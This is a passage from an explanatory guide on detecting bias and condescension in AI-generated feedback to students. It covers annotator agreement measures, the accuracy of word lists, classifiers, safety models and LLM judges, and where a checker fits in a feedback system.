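They agree on 6 + 86 = 92 comments, but chance alone would produce high agreement because most comments are acceptable. Two people who each labelled 10% of comments as violations at random would both say "violation" for 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of comments and "acceptable" for 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so they would agree on 82%.

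*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If each teacher had labelled half the comments as violations and they had still agreed on 92, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.84. The same raw agreement gives a lower kappa when violations are rare. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two AI models labelled 62,096 chatbot answers and agreed on 97% of them, but kappa was 0.60 because only about 5% of the answers had the label they were checking for. Biased comments may be rarer than that, so a report on a checker should give the raw agreement, kappa and the number of violations.

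*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) lists the usual descriptions of kappa values, with 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". It adds that researchers typically want a kappa above 0.67 before drawing conclusions. These cut-offs are conventions, and annotators can still disagree on many comments when kappa is "substantial". For three or more annotators, researchers use related measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which also have a maximum of 1 and equal 0 when agreement is at chance level.

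### How far people agree about condescension and ableism

The closest evidence comes from datasets of condescending language and of ableist language, which expresses prejudice against disabled people. None of the texts is feedback to students, but many of the difficult cases, like those in feedback, are friendly remarks that imply low expectations.

Pérez-Almendros and colleagues had two expert annotators label more than 10,600 news paragraphs as condescending, borderline or not condescending. The annotators chose the same label for about 86% of the paragraphs, but kappa was only 0.41. It rose to 0.61 when the researchers left out every paragraph that either annotator had called borderline. In 590 cases, one annotator saw clear condescension and the other saw none, which is a lot for a dataset that ended up with 995 condescending paragraphs.

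Training annotators does not guarantee better agreement. In *AUTALIC*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) gave nine students an orientation on prejudice against autistic people and a shared glossary. The students then labelled 2,400 sentences from Reddit, with three students to each sentence and the neighbouring sentences for context. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged 0.25. The researchers examined 100 of the most disputed sentences and found that 48 used medical terms or stereotypes. Missing context was the other main problem. A term such as "high-functioning" might be an insult from an outsider or an autistic writer's chosen description, and the annotators often couldn't tell who was writing.

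Members of the affected group don't all agree either. For *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) recruited 110 disabled people who had some training in diversity or disability issues. Each read a short AI-written story about someone with a disability like their own and judged it sentence by sentence. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.175 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.396 for the one about intellectual or learning disabilities. In another story, the smell of fresh coffee gives a blind woman "a sense of accomplishment". A third of the participants in a follow-up study called the sentence ableist because it treats an everyday task as a triumph. Smith and colleagues attribute such variation to the diversity of disabled people's views, not to a failure of the method.

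Annotators may also find it easier to tell that a comment breaks the rule than to say what kind of violation it is. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, annotators agreed much more on whether a sentence contained an evaluation than on which of three kinds it was. So if a filter can reliably judge whether a comment breaks the rule, it should not depend heavily on whether the comment is labelled biased, demeaning or exclusionary.

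### What low agreement does to an accuracy figure

A checker's accuracy is measured against people's labels, so the figure means less when those people disagree. If we treat Teacher A's labels from the earlier example as the truth and Teacher B as the checker, B has a precision of 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.60, so a competent human reader would look like a mediocre checker. A program that copied Teacher A perfectly would score 1.00 against A's labels but only 0.60 against B's.

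Researchers often use the majority label of several annotators, which is more stable than one person's opinion but can hide disagreement. Rizvi and colleagues trained a small language model on their Reddit sentences and report an F1 of 0.90 against the majority label. When annotators split two to one, the model's answer counts as correct only if it matches the majority. The score therefore can't show that any particular reader, autistic or not, would agree with 90% of the model's verdicts.

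A majority vote can also overrule the people best placed to notice a problem. If only one of three annotators recognises a remark as condescending, because she has heard it all her life, the other two will outvote her. Smith and colleagues avoided this by keeping every phrase that at least two of the 15 to 18 people who read each story had independently identified for a similar reason. A filter built on this principle would catch more of what bothers a minority of readers, but it would also raise more flags that most readers would consider mistaken.

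The treatment of borderline cases matters just as much. When Pérez-Almendros and colleagues converted their labels to yes or no, they counted a paragraph as condescending if both annotators had called it borderline. Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026), in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, used the same cut-off to train and test a detector, which had an F1 of 0.528. Some of its errors may be on paragraphs the annotators were unsure about. Dropping borderline cases from the test would probably raise the score, but it would also make the test easier than checking real classroom feedback. Anyone evaluating a checker should therefore ask for separate results on the comments annotators agreed on and those they disagreed on.

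### Getting annotators to agree

Agreement between annotators can improve greatly with practice. Four experts, all with experience of disability, first helped Phutane and colleagues refine the definitions. Three of the researchers then labelled 20 conversations independently, discussed their differences and repeated the exercise with new conversations. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.366 in the first round to 0.655 in the second and 0.71 in the third. The Learning Agency's *Managing Subjectivity in Data Annotation* also recommends two or three rounds, but compares annotators' labels with a gold standard made by experienced coders.

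Rising agreement may mean that the rule has become clearer, that three colleagues have learned one another's habits, or that trainees have learned what the experienced coders want. One way to tell is to have someone who was not in the discussions apply the final written rule. If that person agrees with the others about as well as they agree among themselves, the agreement comes from the rule.

High agreement doesn't make a rule good either. Two people could apply "Flag every comment that contains the word *disability*" with a kappa of 1 and still flag many harmless comments. Once the annotators agree, teachers and students still have to decide whether the rule flags the right comments. Clearer wording alone can't settle two disputes in particular.

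### Is correcting a student's English bias or teaching?

Suppose a classmate of Lucía's writes, "The bus be late, so we miss the start of maths." In African American English, "be late" means the bus is usually late. This use of "be" is grammatically regular, and standard English needs an extra word to express the same thing.

The case for correcting the sentence is that examiners, universities and employers expect standard academic English, and a student who is never told about the difference will be at a disadvantage later. Leaving it uncorrected can amount to feedback withholding, even though it may feel respectful. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, students described as Black received fewer grammar corrections on the same essays, and a filter that treated every such correction as bias would widen that gap.

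The objection to telling a student "This is wrong" is that it presents one group's way of speaking as the norm and another's as a mistake, which fits the definition of exclusionary wording. The correction also takes attention away from the student's argument. A student who gets three comments on verbs and none on evidence learns that the argument matters less than the dialect it is written in.

Some of this disagreement is about phrasing, which a rule can help with. "That isn't proper English" insults the student's variety of the language, while "In formal writing, use 'is usually late' here" teaches the convention without the insult. A workable rule would allow a correction if the assignment's marking criteria call for standard English and the comment names the convention. But many critics object to the criteria themselves. If a school marks down dialect in a personal narrative that doesn't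 need to be formal, a checker that follows the criteria will pass comments those critics would call biased. Before anyone labels a comment, the school has to decide when its criteria should require standard English, because annotators who disagree about that will keep disagreeing about the labels, however carefully they read.

### Is a reference to a student's culture responsive or stereotyping?

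Many teachers try to connect schoolwork with what students know from home, an approach called culturally responsive teaching. Its supporters would say that a familiar example can strengthen an argument, and that feedback that never mentions anyone's background isn't neutral, because its examples usually come from the majority's way of life. The comment about Mum driving to school shows how easily this happens.

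The objection to suggestions about "your culture" is that they often rest on a guess about the student's group, because the generator has only a label or a name to go on. A student who wanted help with an argument about school hours may feel that she has been asked to represent a group.

The two cases differ mostly in where the information came from. If Lucía had described her grandmother's early shifts at a bakery, a comment asking for more about them would be responding to her essay. If she had not, "Could something from your own mornings serve as an example?" would leave the choice to her and would suit any pupil in the class. A rule based on this difference would allow cultural references that respond to something in the essay and flag those that don't. The drawback is that students from minorities would always have to raise their background first, which some teachers would regard as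 a loss. A teacher who knows the student can add a suggestion about their background by hand.

The same principle helps with names for groups, because communities are divided over them. Rizvi and colleagues cite a survey in which 87% of autistic American adults preferred "autistic person" to "person with autism". The disabled participants in the study by Smith and colleagues also objected to "a talented software engineer with autism". A checker that enforced either term would override the preference of some of those surveyed, and enforcing "person with autism" would override the preference of most. If the student has used a term for herself in the essay, the feedback can use the same one.

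## Choosing a checker: word lists, classifiers and language models, and how accurate each is

Once a school has set a rule, it needs a checker to apply the rule to every comment the generator writes. The usual choices are a word list, a classifier trained on labelled examples, a general safety model from an AI company, or an LLM judge. Researchers have tested such checkers on social media posts, news articles, workplace emails and job advertisements, but have published very little about their accuracy on feedback to students. The scores on those other texts help to show how the kinds of checker differ, but a school should not expect the same scores on its own comments.

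Two invented comments on Lucía's essay make the differences easier to see:

> You call the early start "insane". Replace that word with a fact about how much sleep teenagers need.

> Don't worry about evidence. Just filling a page is a real achievement for you!

The comment about sleep is acceptable because it quotes a word from the essay and gives Lucía a replacement. The comment about filling a page is the cheerful but demeaning one from the earlier table.

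### Word lists

A word-list checker compares the words of each comment with a list of forbidden terms and flags the comment if it finds one. Some tools also suggest a replacement. Jacas, Winchester and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of LLMs for Detecting Harmful Computing Terms*, name Alex and Joblint as examples and describe such tools as consistent and easy to scale, but prone to errors where usage is subtle or changing.

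If the list contains "insane", the program wrongly flags the comment about sleep. It wrongly passes the comment about filling a page, because that comment consists entirely of ordinary words. A programmer could make the program ignore anything in quotation marks, which would stop it from flagging the comment about sleep. But it would still flag "Your paragraph on disabled pupils is your strongest" if the list contains "disabled". Adding "achievement" to the list would catch the comment about filling a page, but would also flag many sincere compliments.

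A list's one advantage over a language model is that it never overlooks a term it contains. Jacas and colleagues took 64 computing terms from a database of harmful terminology, such as "blacklist" and "sanity check", each with an example of its use. They asked eight models to identify the harmful or non-inclusive language. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the most terms, 44. Given the same prompt three times, GPT-4 found 35, then 28, then 24. A list of the same terms would find all 64 on every run. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Every example contained a harmful term, so the study didn't measure how often the models would flag harmless text.

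Word lists are close to useless for detecting condescension. Xiang and colleagues point out that words like "crippling" and "vulnerable" occur in both condescending and factual news paragraphs. In their data, a report of a "crippling" drought is acceptable, while a passage about "crippling levels of poverty" and "heartbreaking levels of hopelessness" counts as condescending. Condescension depends on how the writer treats the people described, which a list of single words cannot capture.

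### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, people first label a few thousand texts as acceptable or not. A training program then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its output matches most of the labels. The classifier gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags comments that score above a chosen threshold. Most current classifiers start from a small language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that already encodes a good deal about how English works. Training such a model further on labelled examples is called *fine-tuning*.

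A classifier's response to the two comments depends on those training examples. If they include plenty of cheerful put-downs from real feedback, it may well flag the comment about filling a page. If they consist of hateful posts, it probably won't flag that comment, but it may flag the one about sleep because "insane" is common in insults. In both cases, the classifier gives the teacher a score without explaining it.

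Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent comparison, *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*. They combined 12 English datasets of hateful posts, stereotypes and sentences linking gender to occupations, 46,781 texts in all. They used about half for training and the rest for testing, after removing test texts that closely resembled training texts. Each checker had to identify which of nine characteristics, such as race, age or disability, a text targeted, if any. The table shows how well some of the checkers separated biased from unbiased texts. "Examples" are labelled texts that the researchers added to the prompt.

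| Checker | Biased texts missed | Unbiased texts flagged | F1 | Median time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 8.2% | 29.9% | 0.91 | 13 ms |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned with weights | 4.7% | 22.5% | 0.94 | 102 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety model), no examples | 44.0% | 18.4% | 0.69 | 305 ms |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, no examples | 10.8% | 68.6% | 0.84 | 307 ms |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, 10 examples | 2.1% | 74.6% | 0.87 | 378 ms |
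| Llama-3.1-70B as judge, no examples | 15.3% | 52.7% | 0.83 | 545 ms |
| Llama-3.1-70B as judge, 10 examples | 4.6% | 55.7% | 0.89 | 591 ms |

The fine-tuned models are far smaller and faster than the judges, and they have much lower false positive rates. Their F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because about 70% of the texts in the collection are biased and a checker that flagged every text would have an F1 of about 0.82. Violations are probably much rarer in school feedback. If 20 comments in 1,000 broke the rule and the error rates in the table carried over, the best classifier, DeBERTa, would catch 19 of the 20 but would also flag about 220 acceptable comments.

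A developer can reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. The "weights" in the table make rare categories count for more during training. They cut the share of biased texts that another model, RoBERTa-large, missed from 9.7% to 3.3%, but raised the share of unbiased texts it flagged from 22.1% to 32.5%.

The averages also obscure poor performance on some kinds of text. Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large was much worse at detecting texts that targeted gender and sexual orientation together than texts that targeted only one of them, with a gap of up to 44 percentage points. The gap was 16 points for Llama-3.1-70B with 10 examples. A test set for feedback should therefore include some remarks that combine two characteristics, such as a remark about "girls from immigrant families".

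Majumdar and colleagues trained and tested on the same 12 sources, which helps a classifier score well. In *BiasGuard*, by contrast, Fan, Chen and Liu (2025) tested a classifier on five datasets, only one of which, ToxiGen, it had been trained on. ToxiGen is a collection of AI-written statements about minorities. The classifier judged 90% of the ToxiGen texts correctly, but only 41 to 60% of the texts from the other four datasets.

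### Condescension as a harder case

The comment about filling a page is condescending, and condescension is hard to detect. Xiang and colleagues tested a fine-tuned BERT model on 1,046 news paragraphs, of which 105 were condescending. It had a precision of 0.565 and a recall of 0.495, giving an F1 of 0.528. It flagged about 92 paragraphs, 52 of them correctly, and missed the other 53 condescending ones. Its accuracy works out at 91%, compared with 90% for a checker that never flags anything.

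Small training decisions greatly affected the detector's accuracy. Going through the training data twice instead of four times raised recall from 0.31 to 0.50. Condescending paragraphs were scarce, so the researchers added nine copies of each, with one word deleted from every copy. The detector then flagged nearly everything, with a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.10.

Older systems have done better on the same dataset. In *PclGPT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report 0.774 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa model and 0.811 for PclGPT, a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained PclGPT first on about 1.1 million Reddit posts and then on labelled examples of condescension. Both scores average the F1 for condescending paragraphs with the F1 for ordinary paragraphs, which are much easier to classify, so they are not directly comparable with 0.528. Averaged the same way, the score of Xiang and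 colleagues' detector would be about 0.74. PclGPT's F1 on the condescending paragraphs alone was probably near 0.65. The test paragraphs may have differed, so the exact gap means little, but the 2026 detector is clearly not an advance on the 2024 systems, and even PclGPT makes many mistakes.

Wang and colleagues also found that the detectors recognised condescension towards poor families and homeless people more easily than condescension towards migrants. A school with many immigrant pupils would want to check for the same weakness.

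### General safety models

AI companies train safety models to keep hate, threats, sexual content and other dangerous material out of their products. Some are classifiers, and others are language models that return a category. Because the company has already chosen the categories and trained the model, a developer can add it to a feedback system with very little work. Examples include OpenAI's Moderation API, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma.

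Such a model would almost certainly pass both comments on Lucía's essay. It would be right about the one on sleep, but it would wrongly pass the one about filling a page because nothing in it resembles hate or a threat. It would probably pass "As English is not your first language, keep your sentences short" for the same reason.

In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 detected obvious hostility much better than stereotypes. With 10 examples in the prompt, its F1 was 0.90 on a set of hateful posts and 0.84 on ToxiGen, where it beat every other model they compared. Its F1 was 0.36 on StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes, and zero on BEC-Pro, a set of sentences linking gender to occupations.

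Fan and colleagues found the same weakness in commercial services. One of their datasets contains implicit toxicity, meaning harmful texts without openly abusive language. OpenAI's Moderation API classified only 25.5% of these texts correctly, and nearly all of its errors were harmful texts that it failed to flag. Azure's service classified 49.1% correctly. Both companies can update their services at any time, so the exact figures may be out of date.

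Toxicity scores are also poor at catching condescension. Wang and colleagues ran hateful and condescending texts through Google's Perspective API, which rates toxicity from 0 to 1, and the condescending texts scored much lower. Lowering the threshold to catch them would probably not help much, because blunt but fair criticism may well score higher than condescending praise for filling a page.

### LLM judges

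An LLM judge receives the comment with an instruction and writes a verdict, usually with a reason. Its great advantage is that the developer can state the school's rule in plain language, include the student's essay, and revise the instruction within minutes. The judge can also quote the offending phrase, so a teacher can quickly see whether the objection makes sense.

A model given only the question "Is this comment biased?" could flag or pass either comment. It might flag one for the word "insane", or pass the other because it is encouraging. A rule that forbids belittling the student but allows criticism of the work gives the model a clear basis for flagging "a real achievement for you" and passing the comment about sleep. Developers can also add labelled examples or have the model reason before it answers. The research suggests that these three measures help to very different degrees.

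Written rules seem to help most. When Fan and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a verdict without criteria, it correctly judged 58.0% of the texts in SBIC, a dataset of posts with biased implications. They then added definitions of different kinds of bias, and steps for examining the sentence and the writer's attitude before applying the rules. Accuracy rose to 80.8%, and the share of false positives fell from 40.4% to 5.6%. On RedditBias, a set of stereotypes from the forum Reddit, accuracy rose from 53.9% to 75.0%. On ToxiGen, it rose by less than two percentage points.

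A DeepSeek model trained to reason at length still needed the criteria. It scored 51.6% on SBIC without them, lower than GPT-4o, and 93.6% with them. Fan and colleagues also trained their own model, BiasGuard, first on a larger model's worked reasoning about the rules and then on its own answers, favouring correct chains of reasoning over incorrect ones. BiasGuard was the most accurate checker on three of the five datasets, but on SBIC it reached only 74.0%, behind all three of the ordinary models that had the rules in their prompts. A small developer can therefore get much of the benefit from a well-written rule, without training a model. Fan and colleagues add that nobody can verify the reasoning itself, so a fluent explanation doesn't prove that the verdict is right.

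Giving a language model labelled examples mostly reduces the number of biased texts it misses. Majumdar and colleagues used embeddings to retrieve the labelled examples closest in meaning to each text. Five retrieved examples cut the share of biased texts that Llama-3.1-70B missed from 15.3% to 4.6%, and going from five to ten changed little. Retrieved examples also worked better than random ones. But with five examples, the share of unbiased texts that Llama wrongly flagged rose from 52.7% to 58.1%. For another large model, Qwen-2.5-72B, that share fell from 68.7% to 55.1%.

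A larger model is not always more accurate. The 70-billion-parameter Llama flagged fewer unbiased texts than the 8-billion one, but without examples it also missed more biased ones. When given examples, the smaller GLM-4-9B was better than the large Llama and Qwen models at naming exactly which groups a text targeted. All of these models are at least two years old, and false positive rates may well be lower with the newer models that have replaced them. Their errors still show why catching nearly all biased text is not enough reason to trust a model as a judge.

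Older models struggled to detect condescension even when given a clear definition. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of condescending language and tested it on the news paragraphs. Its averaged F1 was 0.543, while a checker that never flagged anything would score about 0.47. GPT-4 has also long been superseded, and there is no comparable score for a current model.

### Microaggressions in workplace emails

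Language models can also flag too little. Akben and Satko (2025), in *Advancing Harmful Content Detection in Organizational Research*, took 1,000 workplace emails and inserted microaggressions, or subtle slights against members of a group, into 500 of them. Two people who did not know which emails had been changed checked the result, with agreement (kappa) above 0.75. A language model given a simple instruction and no examples had a precision of 0.98 but a recall of only 0.50.

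That is almost the opposite of what Majumdar and colleagues found, and the unbiased texts in each test may explain much of the difference. Ordinary office emails seldom mention anyone's race or gender, so they contain little that could trigger a false alarm. The unbiased texts in the larger benchmark often do, for instance to complain about prejudice. Most feedback on essays is like the emails in this respect, but a comment on an essay about racism, or on a student's account of her own disability, is more like the benchmark texts that caused false alarms.

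Akben and Satko also replaced verdicts with comparisons. The model receives two emails and answers only which one shows the problem more strongly. A formula from chess, the Elo rating, turns many such answers into a score for each email. If emails A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected probability that the model picks A is

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

After the comparison, A's new rating is

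R_A + K × (S − P(A))

where S is 1 if the model picked A and 0 if it picked B, and K determines how far one result can move a rating. Two emails that both start at 1,500 have an even chance. With a K of 32, the one that the model picks rises to 1,516 and the other falls to 1,484. A surprising result moves the ratings further than an expected one.

The comparison method had a precision, recall and F1 of 0.82, while the direct question had an F1 of 0.66. Older classifiers based on word patterns had recall of 0.77 to 0.84 but precision of 0.71 to 0.73, so their F1 was also below 0.82.

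Comparisons may still be the wrong choice for a school. The published figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 1% with the direct question to 18% with comparisons. Half of the emails contained a microaggression, but among 1,000 comments with only 20 violations, the direct question would catch 10 and wrongly flag about 10, while comparisons would catch 16 and wrongly flag about 176. Comparisons also require several calls to the model for each comment and a stock of other comments to compare it with. They might be better used to rank a large batch of old feedback, so that people can read the worst comments first.

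### Whether the judge applies the rule in its prompt

A language model used as a checker can classify most comments correctly without following its instructions. If harsh comments also tend to be demeaning, a model that reacts only to harshness will usually be right, but it will wrongly flag harsh comments that are fair and miss gentle ones that belittle.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested for this problem in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*. They had GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B judge the same texts under one criterion at a time. The appearance criterion covered only prominent offensive wording and excluded mild, joking or quoted words. The intention criterion covered the writer's harmful purpose, and the demonstration criterion covered usable instructions for causing harm. The texts came from four collections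 of online comments, posts and conversations with chatbots.

On mixed labels, which count a text as unsafe for any of several reasons, GPT-5.2 caught at least 92% of the unsafe texts in every collection. When each criterion was scored separately on news-site comments, it caught 94% of the texts that broke the appearance criterion, but its accuracy was only 63% because it flagged so many acceptable comments. It caught 33% of the comments that broke the intention criterion, and Gemini caught 25%. Both models were still more than 90% accurate on that criterion because few of the comments had hostile intent.

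The most revealing test used texts that broke one criterion but not another. In one, a person asked a chatbot how to kill someone and get away with it. The question has a harmful purpose but contains no instructions, so it breaks the intention criterion but not the demonstration criterion. Llama flagged it under both. When a text broke only one of these two criteria, the four models judged both correctly between 6% and 53% of the time, depending on the model and the collection of texts.

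Some of those errors may be disagreements. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, such as offensive vocabulary and neutral reporting, and fixed formulas turned the scores into the answers counted as correct. Five people with experience in language research checked 200 texts, and their majority verdict matched the formulas for 82% of the texts on appearance, 84% on intention and 98% on demonstration. Zhang and colleagues also say clearer instructions might help. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, and online abuse is very different from feedback on essays.

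Even so, the experiment is directly relevant to a rule that forbids belittling the student but allows bluntness. The comment about sleep contains a quoted word of the kind these models tended to flag despite instructions not to. A developer can easily run a similar check by asking the judge two separate questions about each comment, whether it is harsh and whether it belittles the student. If the two answers nearly always match on a set of comments where they shouldn't, the judge is not applying the rule.

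### What happens on unfamiliar texts

Feedback differs from most of the texts in these studies. It addresses one reader as "you", it is meant to criticise, it is nearly always polite, and judging it may require reading the student's essay. Three studies in related fields suggest how much accuracy a checker can lose when it is used on a different kind of text.

Mohammadi, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Conversations, Real Results*, looked for non-inclusive wording in Italian job advertisements. Italian job titles often have a gender. *Infermiere* is a male nurse, while *insegnante* can be a teacher of either sex. The researchers took sentences from real advertisements, swapped in masculine, feminine and neutral words to produce thousands of artificial ones, and fine-tuned a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-mini, on them. The model correctly classified 99.1% of the artificial advertisements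 it had not trained on, but only 71.3% of real ones. It caught only 58% of the real advertisements that were non-inclusive.

GPT-4o mini, given examples in its prompt but no further training, caught 74% of the non-inclusive texts in the real advertisements but also flagged 45% of the inclusive ones. The percentages imply a real test set of only about 94 texts, so they are rough, but the drop from 99% to 71% is too large to be due to chance. A developer who asks a language model to invent 5,000 biased comments, trains a checker on them and tests it on another 1,000 from the same source will learn little about how well the checker works on real feedback.

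The closest educational test with detailed results relied on GPT-4, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content* (2024), Stowe, Longwill and colleagues at ETS, an American testing organisation, screened 601 AI-written texts for an English exam, of which 118 had a fairness problem. Some required outside knowledge, such as what Taylor Swift's Eras Tour was. Others were likely to upset people, such as one that mentioned someone in hospital with Covid-19.

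A short prompt about bias in general found none of these problems in the first trials, and a long summary of the organisation's fairness guidelines didn't work either. A prompt based on problems the researchers had seen in their own data did much better, with an F1 of 0.70. Adding examples and having GPT-4 rewrite the prompt after each mistake improved it further. After too many rewrites, though, the prompt became unwieldy and contradictory, so the researchers recommend using only six to 20 texts.

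The best version had an F1 of just under 0.8 on new texts of familiar types. On two types of exam text that the researchers kept out of development, no method scored above 0.46, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa model fell to 0.20. The test sets had only 48 and 66 texts. Problems of knowledge, such as assuming that everyone knows about barbecues on the Fourth of July, were also harder to find than upsetting content. No method caught more than 47% of them, while one caught 75% of the upsetting texts. A feedback comment that assumes everyone unwraps presents at Christmas has much the same problem, so exclusionary wording may be the hardest part of the rule to automate.

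Bin Shiha's University of Leeds doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence for Bias Detection in Higher Education Online Content* (2026), reports a similar loss with university teaching materials. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini improved its detection of bias in humanities texts, but the improvement carried over poorly to transcripts of data science and programming lectures. A checker tuned on comments about history essays could have the same trouble with comments about lab reports.

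### What speaks for each kind

| Checker | Work to set up | Time per comment | Explanation | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Writing the list and keeping it current | Almost none | The matching word | Flags harmless uses, misses anything unlisted |
| Trained classifier | Labelling thousands of comments | About 0.01 to 0.1 seconds | A score | Unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of text |
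| General safety model | Very little | About 0.3 seconds for Llama Guard 3 | A category at most | Misses stereotypes and condescension |
| LLM judge | Writing a rule and choosing examples | About 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, more with long reasoning | A reason and a quotation | Depends on model and prompt, from missing half to flagging most acceptable texts |

The speed differences in the table matter little for a single class. A judge that takes 0.6 seconds per comment can check five comments for each of 30 students in a minute and a half. A classifier's speed matters more to a company that checks millions of comments, because the fees or computing power for a large model add up.

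Training a classifier also takes little computing time. Xiang and colleagues needed about 15 minutes on a single local graphics processor, and Mohammadi and colleagues needed 27 minutes. The main expense is paying people to read and label enough real feedback, especially because violations may be so rare that people have to read thousands of comments to find a few dozen.

An LLM judge given a specific written rule and a few real borderline comments is the most sensible starting point for a school or small developer. It is the only kind of checker that can apply the school's own rule as written and give a reason that a teacher can agree or disagree with. A short list of slurs costs almost nothing to run alongside it and reliably catches the listed words. A general safety model is worth adding for threats and open hatred, but it should not be counted on to detect bias. Once teachers have reviewed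 several thousand of the judge's verdicts, including a sample of the comments it passed, a developer has the labelled feedback needed to train a classifier. Without that sample, the classifier would learn nothing about the violations the judge misses.

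## Placing the checker in a feedback system

A checker can have good precision and recall in a test and still fail to protect students once a developer connects it to a feedback system. It might examine a draft that another model then rewrites, or lack the essay it needs to judge a compliment. If it times out, the system might release the comment unchecked. Researchers who have built such checks have handled these problems quite differently. They mostly measured how useful or factually accurate the feedback was, so their work is better evidence on how to connect a checker than on how much bias one would catch.

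### Checking the text that the student will read

Zhang and Luo's system comes closest to a bias filter for feedback, because one of its five agents, the Equity Monitor, checks for biased or exclusionary phrasing. But the paper describes this agent's work in two incompatible ways.

According to the text, the Equity Monitor reviews the explanation that another agent, the Evaluator, gives for its scores. In the printed algorithm, however, the two agents run at the same time, alongside the agent that writes questions for the learner. Each receives only the reflection and the scoring rubric. If the algorithm is accurate, the Equity Monitor can't review the Evaluator's explanation and could only give general advice based on the reflection and the rubric. The researchers have published their code, so a developer copying the design can check which version the code follows.

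Another weakness of both versions is that the Aggregator writes the learner's comment after the Equity Monitor has finished. Suppose the Evaluator writes that Lucía's sentences are too long "for someone still learning English", and the Equity Monitor proposes deleting those words. The Aggregator must then apply that correction while condensing everything into 120 words. It may leave the phrase in or introduce a similar one, such as "Short sentences will help while your English improves." The last agent examines the finished comment, but its stated purpose is to catch inconsistencies and omissions. If it requests a rewrite, the system doesn't check the new version.

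Zhang and Luo evaluated the comments on 84 reflections, one by each of the 28 learners from the beginning, middle and end of the course. The graders rated five qualities separately. Empathy and tone averaged 4.22 out of 5, followed by correctness at 4.08, alignment with the marking criteria at 3.92 and depth at 3.85. Actionability, meaning specific suggestions for improvement, scored lowest at 3.76. The overall average was just below the researchers' target of 4.0.

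The comments were therefore somewhat stronger in kindness than in guidance on what to do next. The researchers did not test the system without the Equity Monitor, so it is unclear whether it contributed to this result. They also don't report how many phrases it flagged, so it may not have improved any comments. Its accuracy is unknown too, because nobody labelled the comments as biased or acceptable and none of the five rated qualities concerned bias.

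The study measured the fairness of scores, but not of the wording of the feedback. On a scale from 0 to 3, the Evaluator's scores were off by an average of 0.90 points for weak reflections and 0.40 for stronger ones. Only 12 of the 84 reflections were in the weak group. The researchers collected no sensitive demographic data, so they could not compare the comments that different groups received.

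ICLR 2025, an AI conference, used a safer order. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that commented on the conference's peer reviews. Its feedback went to the reviewers rather than to students, but it also told people how to improve a piece of writing. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 drafted suggestions separately. A third merged the two lists, a fourth removed wrong or petty suggestions, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format.

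Four automatic tests then examined the finished text. It failed if a suggestion did any of the following:

- praised the reviewer without proposing an improvement
- addressed the paper's authors instead of the reviewer
- repeated what the reviewer had already written
- had the wrong format

When a text failed, the system reran the whole process and put the new text through the same tests. If that text also failed, the system posted nothing.

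Of the 22,467 reviews chosen to receive feedback, 18,946 got it and 2,692 didn't need any. The tests blocked feedback on the remaining 829, about 4% of the reviews for which the system had something to suggest. Thakkar and colleagues developed each test on no more than five examples. They don't report how many of the 829 blocked texts were faulty or how many faulty texts passed, so the 4% figure doesn't show how accurate the tests were.

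In their large randomised trial, 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. But the trial compared feedback with no feedback, so it can't show what the tests contributed, and none of the tests were for bias. The order of the steps is still useful for a bias filter, because every text that reached a reviewer had passed the tests in its final form.

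Any step that changes the wording after the check undoes this protection. Shortening a comment, translating it for a parent, or using a template that puts "Brilliant work, Lucía!" above every comment can introduce a new problem. An additional check on the generator's notes can't replace the check on the final text, but it may still be worth adding, since a phrase like "for someone still learning English" is easier to spot before another model has softened it.

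The student's work may also change while the system is preparing a comment. *A pedagogically guided LLM framework for scaffolding human-AI cocreation* (2026) handles this by checking the current activity and the learners' relevant entries one last time just before delivery. An outdated request can go through the checks once more, and if it is still outdated, the students get a fixed referral notice instead. Without this final check, Lucía could add a study to her second paragraph and then receive a comment that the paragraph has no evidence.

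### What the checker receives along with the comment

The simplest checker receives only the comment. It costs little to run, keeps the essay private, and can catch a phrase like "girls like us". Rori, a WhatsApp mathematics tutor used mainly by low-income middle-school students in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda, has safeguards of this type. *Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning* (Levonian, Henkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a short conversation added to Rori in which GPT-3.5 introduced students to the idea that ability grows with practice.

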